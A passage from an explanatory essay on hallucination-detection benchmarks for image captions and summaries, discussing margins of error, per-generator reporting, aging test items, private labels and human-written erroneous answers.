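| Average | 67.0 | 73.5 |

The average rises by 6.5 points, but the new version is 6 points worse on generator D, the one people are most likely to use. With 200 errors among 2,500 sentences from that generator, the margin of error on the drop could be as large as 6 points, so the drop might be due to chance. With 800 errors among 10,000 sentences, the margin would be about 3 points and the drop would be clear.

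The actual results include milder cases. GPT-5-mini averages 7.5 points more than the older GPT-4o but scores 3.8 points less on Gemini 3 Pro's captions. The 3.8-point difference is within the margin of error, so the higher average is not evidence that GPT-5-mini does better on the newest generator.

A benchmark that tracks progress therefore has to keep its old items, to show whether the detector has changed, and add outputs from new generators, to show whether it works on current text. An average over a changing set of generators mixes these two results. The builders also have to record which generator produced each item. This takes almost no effort at the time, but the information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

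Old test items eventually become too easy to tell detectors apart. On Foil, an older set of captions whose errors come from replacing single words, Gemma-3 27B scores 91.8 and Llama-4 109B scores 90.3. On ShareGPT's captions, Llama-4 is 13 points ahead. Publishing the labels creates another risk, since later models may train on them. Mickus and colleagues keep their test labels private and score submissions online.

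Researchers who study text began grouping results by generator several years earlier. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) introduced AggreFact, which divides summaries into three groups by the age of the model that wrote them. Its builders thought that a detector's performance on outdated models' errors might be a poor guide to its performance on modern models' errors. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) tested detectors on newer models' summaries from AggreFact, and none reached a balanced accuracy of 80%. The newest group consists of fine-tuned models such as BART and T5, which are now old too. OpenHalDet also reports detectors' scores separately for each generator.

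*FIZZ* (2024) gives a margin of error for each detector on AggreFact's newest group. DAE, an entailment-based detector, had a balanced accuracy of 70.2 ± 2.3 on summaries of BBC articles and 65.4 ± 4.4 on summaries of CNN articles. QuestEval, a question-based detector, had 59.5 ± 2.7 on the BBC summaries and 70.2 ± 3.2 on the CNN summaries. DAE's lead on the BBC summaries is too large to be chance, but QuestEval's lead on the CNN summaries might be chance.

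Mickus and colleagues propose having people write the erroneous answers, so that a benchmark doesn't depend on generators. Their dataset, SHEEP, has 1,600 such answers about images, in four languages. They ran ten detectors on these answers and on answers from five models. The detectors' F1 scores on the human-written answers correlated with their scores on each model's answers at 0.71 to 0.92, so the human-written errors were a reasonable guide to results on those models.

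Human-written errors are a good candidate for the fixed part of a benchmark, because writers can include enough of each type, but they can't fully replace new model output. Gemma 3 classified 66% of the human-written answers correctly, a higher share than for answers from any of the five models, so people may write errors that are easier to recognize. All five models were open and had at most 27 billion parameters, so the correlations may be lower for the subtler errors of a model like Gemini 3 Pro.

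HalDec-Bench has the recorded generators and old items needed for such tracking, but it also needs regular updates. As of May 2026, its project page listed no results for newer detectors and no captions from newer generators.
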